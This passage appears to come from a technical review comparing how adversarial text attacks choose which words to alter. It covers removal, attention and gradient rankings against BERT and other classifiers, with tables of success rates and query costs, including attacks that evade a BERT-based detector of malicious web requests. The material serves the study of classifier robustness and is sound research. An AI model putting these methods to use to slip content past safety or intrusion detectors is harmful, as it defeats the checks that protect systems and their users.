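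The fair comparison is between the removal and attention attacks, which differ only in how they choose the word. Choosing by removal score found a vulnerable word in BERT three times as often as choosing the word with the highest attention weight. Attention weights identified vulnerable words reasonably well in the recurrent network but poorly in the BERT model without pre-training, where the highest and lowest weights gave nearly the same result. On MNLI, the success rates against BERT were 75% for removal, 54% for the highest attention weight and 53% for the lowest.

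The last two rows of the table are much weaker evidence about word choice. The random attack made a single substitution, while the removal attack could go through the entire vocabulary. The attack in text order tried every word but only with synonyms, so its low success rate mostly shows that a single synonym rarely changes BERT's label.

This attack also differs from the usual one because its replacements were unrestricted. When people labelled the altered reviews from the removal attack on BERT, only 64.6% of their labels matched the originals, so the replacements had often changed the meaning. Hsieh and colleagues warn that such an attack may turn a "good restaurant" into a "bad restaurant". When they instead chose replacements by the similarity of the whole sentence, the attack succeeded on 50% of the reviews rather than 52%. They did not test a gradient ranking, so the experiment supports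 removal over attention but doesn't show how removal compares with gradients.

Lei and colleagues compared attacks that used gradients under a limit on changes to the text. The table also gives the attacks' success rates on emails and under a stricter limit of 5%.

| Texts | Limit on words changed | Greedy search | Gradient chooses the words | Gradient also chooses replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
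| Yelp | 5% | 12.7% | 20.7% | 4.2% |
| Yelp | 20% | 45.0% | 55.9% | 9.1% |
| Emails | 5% | 5.1% | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Emails | 20% | 24.9% | 45.3% | 3.4% |

Gradients can evidently find useful words under either limit. The results are weaker evidence that gradients choose words better than queries do, because the attack that used the gradient only to choose words could change up to five per round, while greedy search changed one. Changing several words at once makes the effect easier to detect in a network with random noise. It may also have let the attack exceed the limit, because Lei and colleagues' pseudocode checks the limit only between rounds. In a 150-word review, a 5% limit allows seven changed words, but an attack that changed five in the first round could start another and finish with ten. A search that changes one word at a time could exceed the limit by only one. A direct test would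 keep the rounds of five and compare choosing the words by removal, by gradient and at random.

### Comparisons of complete attacks from 2026

Two comparisons from 2026 include both removal and gradient rankings, but they compare complete attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* compares BAE, which ranks words by removal, with A2T, which ranks them by gradient. It reports the target classifier's accuracy after each attack and the average number of queries. The paper treats both as black-box attacks, although A2T needs access to the model's gradients.

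| Target and texts | Accuracy before | After BAE | Queries | After A2T | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, film-review sentences | 76.8% | 27.6% | 59 | 44.3% | 16 |
| Recurrent network, film-review sentences | 77.9% | 25.0% | 57 | 38.6% | 14 |
| BERT, film-review sentences | 84.2% | 36.5% | 63 | 59.8% | 18 |
| Convolutional network, AG News | 91.6% | 73.9% | 114 | 82.2% | 27 |
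| Recurrent network, AG News | 91.6% | 73.5% | 116 | 77.5% | 25 |
| BERT, AG News | 95.1% | 81.6% | 123 | 82.9% | 27 |

BAE always lowered accuracy more, but it used about four times as many queries. On AG News with BERT, it lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points more.

The ranking methods can't explain all of the difference between BAE and A2T. On the film-review sentences, BAE used about 43 more queries than A2T, but scoring 20 words by removal takes only about 20 queries, so the rest must have gone on testing more replacements. BAE also uses a language model to find words that fit the gap, while A2T looks for synonyms in counter-fitted embeddings. In one review, BAE replaced "powerful" with "short", and A2T replaced it with "emphatic". Replacements that stray further from the original meaning make it easier to fool a model, whatever order the attack tries the words in.

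GAversary, the paper's own attack, picks words at random instead of ranking them by importance, and evolves a population of altered texts. It lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on film-review sentences to 5.8% with 92 queries on average, but changed 21.4% of the words, compared with 12.9% for BAE and 13.7% for A2T. An attacker willing to change more of the text can therefore lower accuracy sharply without ranking the words.

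*WADBERT* (2026) reports the opposite order for removal and gradient attacks. The attacks target a BERT-based detector that flags malicious web requests, such as attempts to break into a database. The gradient-ranked attack was a version of A2T that takes its replacements from a language model.

| Attack | Ranking | Success, first dataset | Queries | Success, second dataset | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
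| TextFooler | Removal | 15.8% | 52 | 18.6% | 96 |
| BERT-Attack | Removal | 16.6% | 108 | 26.5% | 178 |
| BAE | Removal | 20.7% | 19 | 22.9% | 139 |
| A2T with a language model | Gradient | 35.1% | 7 | 36.3% | 57 |

*WADBERT* suggests that the gradient ranking explains A2T's lead. BAE is the closest comparison, because both attacks get their replacements from a language model. But A2T also changed more of each request than BAE, 10.8% against 8.3% on the first dataset and 4.4% against 2.5% on the second, and the attacks may have filtered replacements differently. *WADBERT* also cautions that A2T's query counts aren't directly comparable with the others, because A2T also uses gradient information.

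Some of the successes may be useless to a real attacker. *WADBERT* notes that its measures of text similarity don't guarantee that an altered request is still valid or carries out its attack. If a replacement breaks the malicious command, the detector's new answer could be correct, but the attempt would still count as a success.
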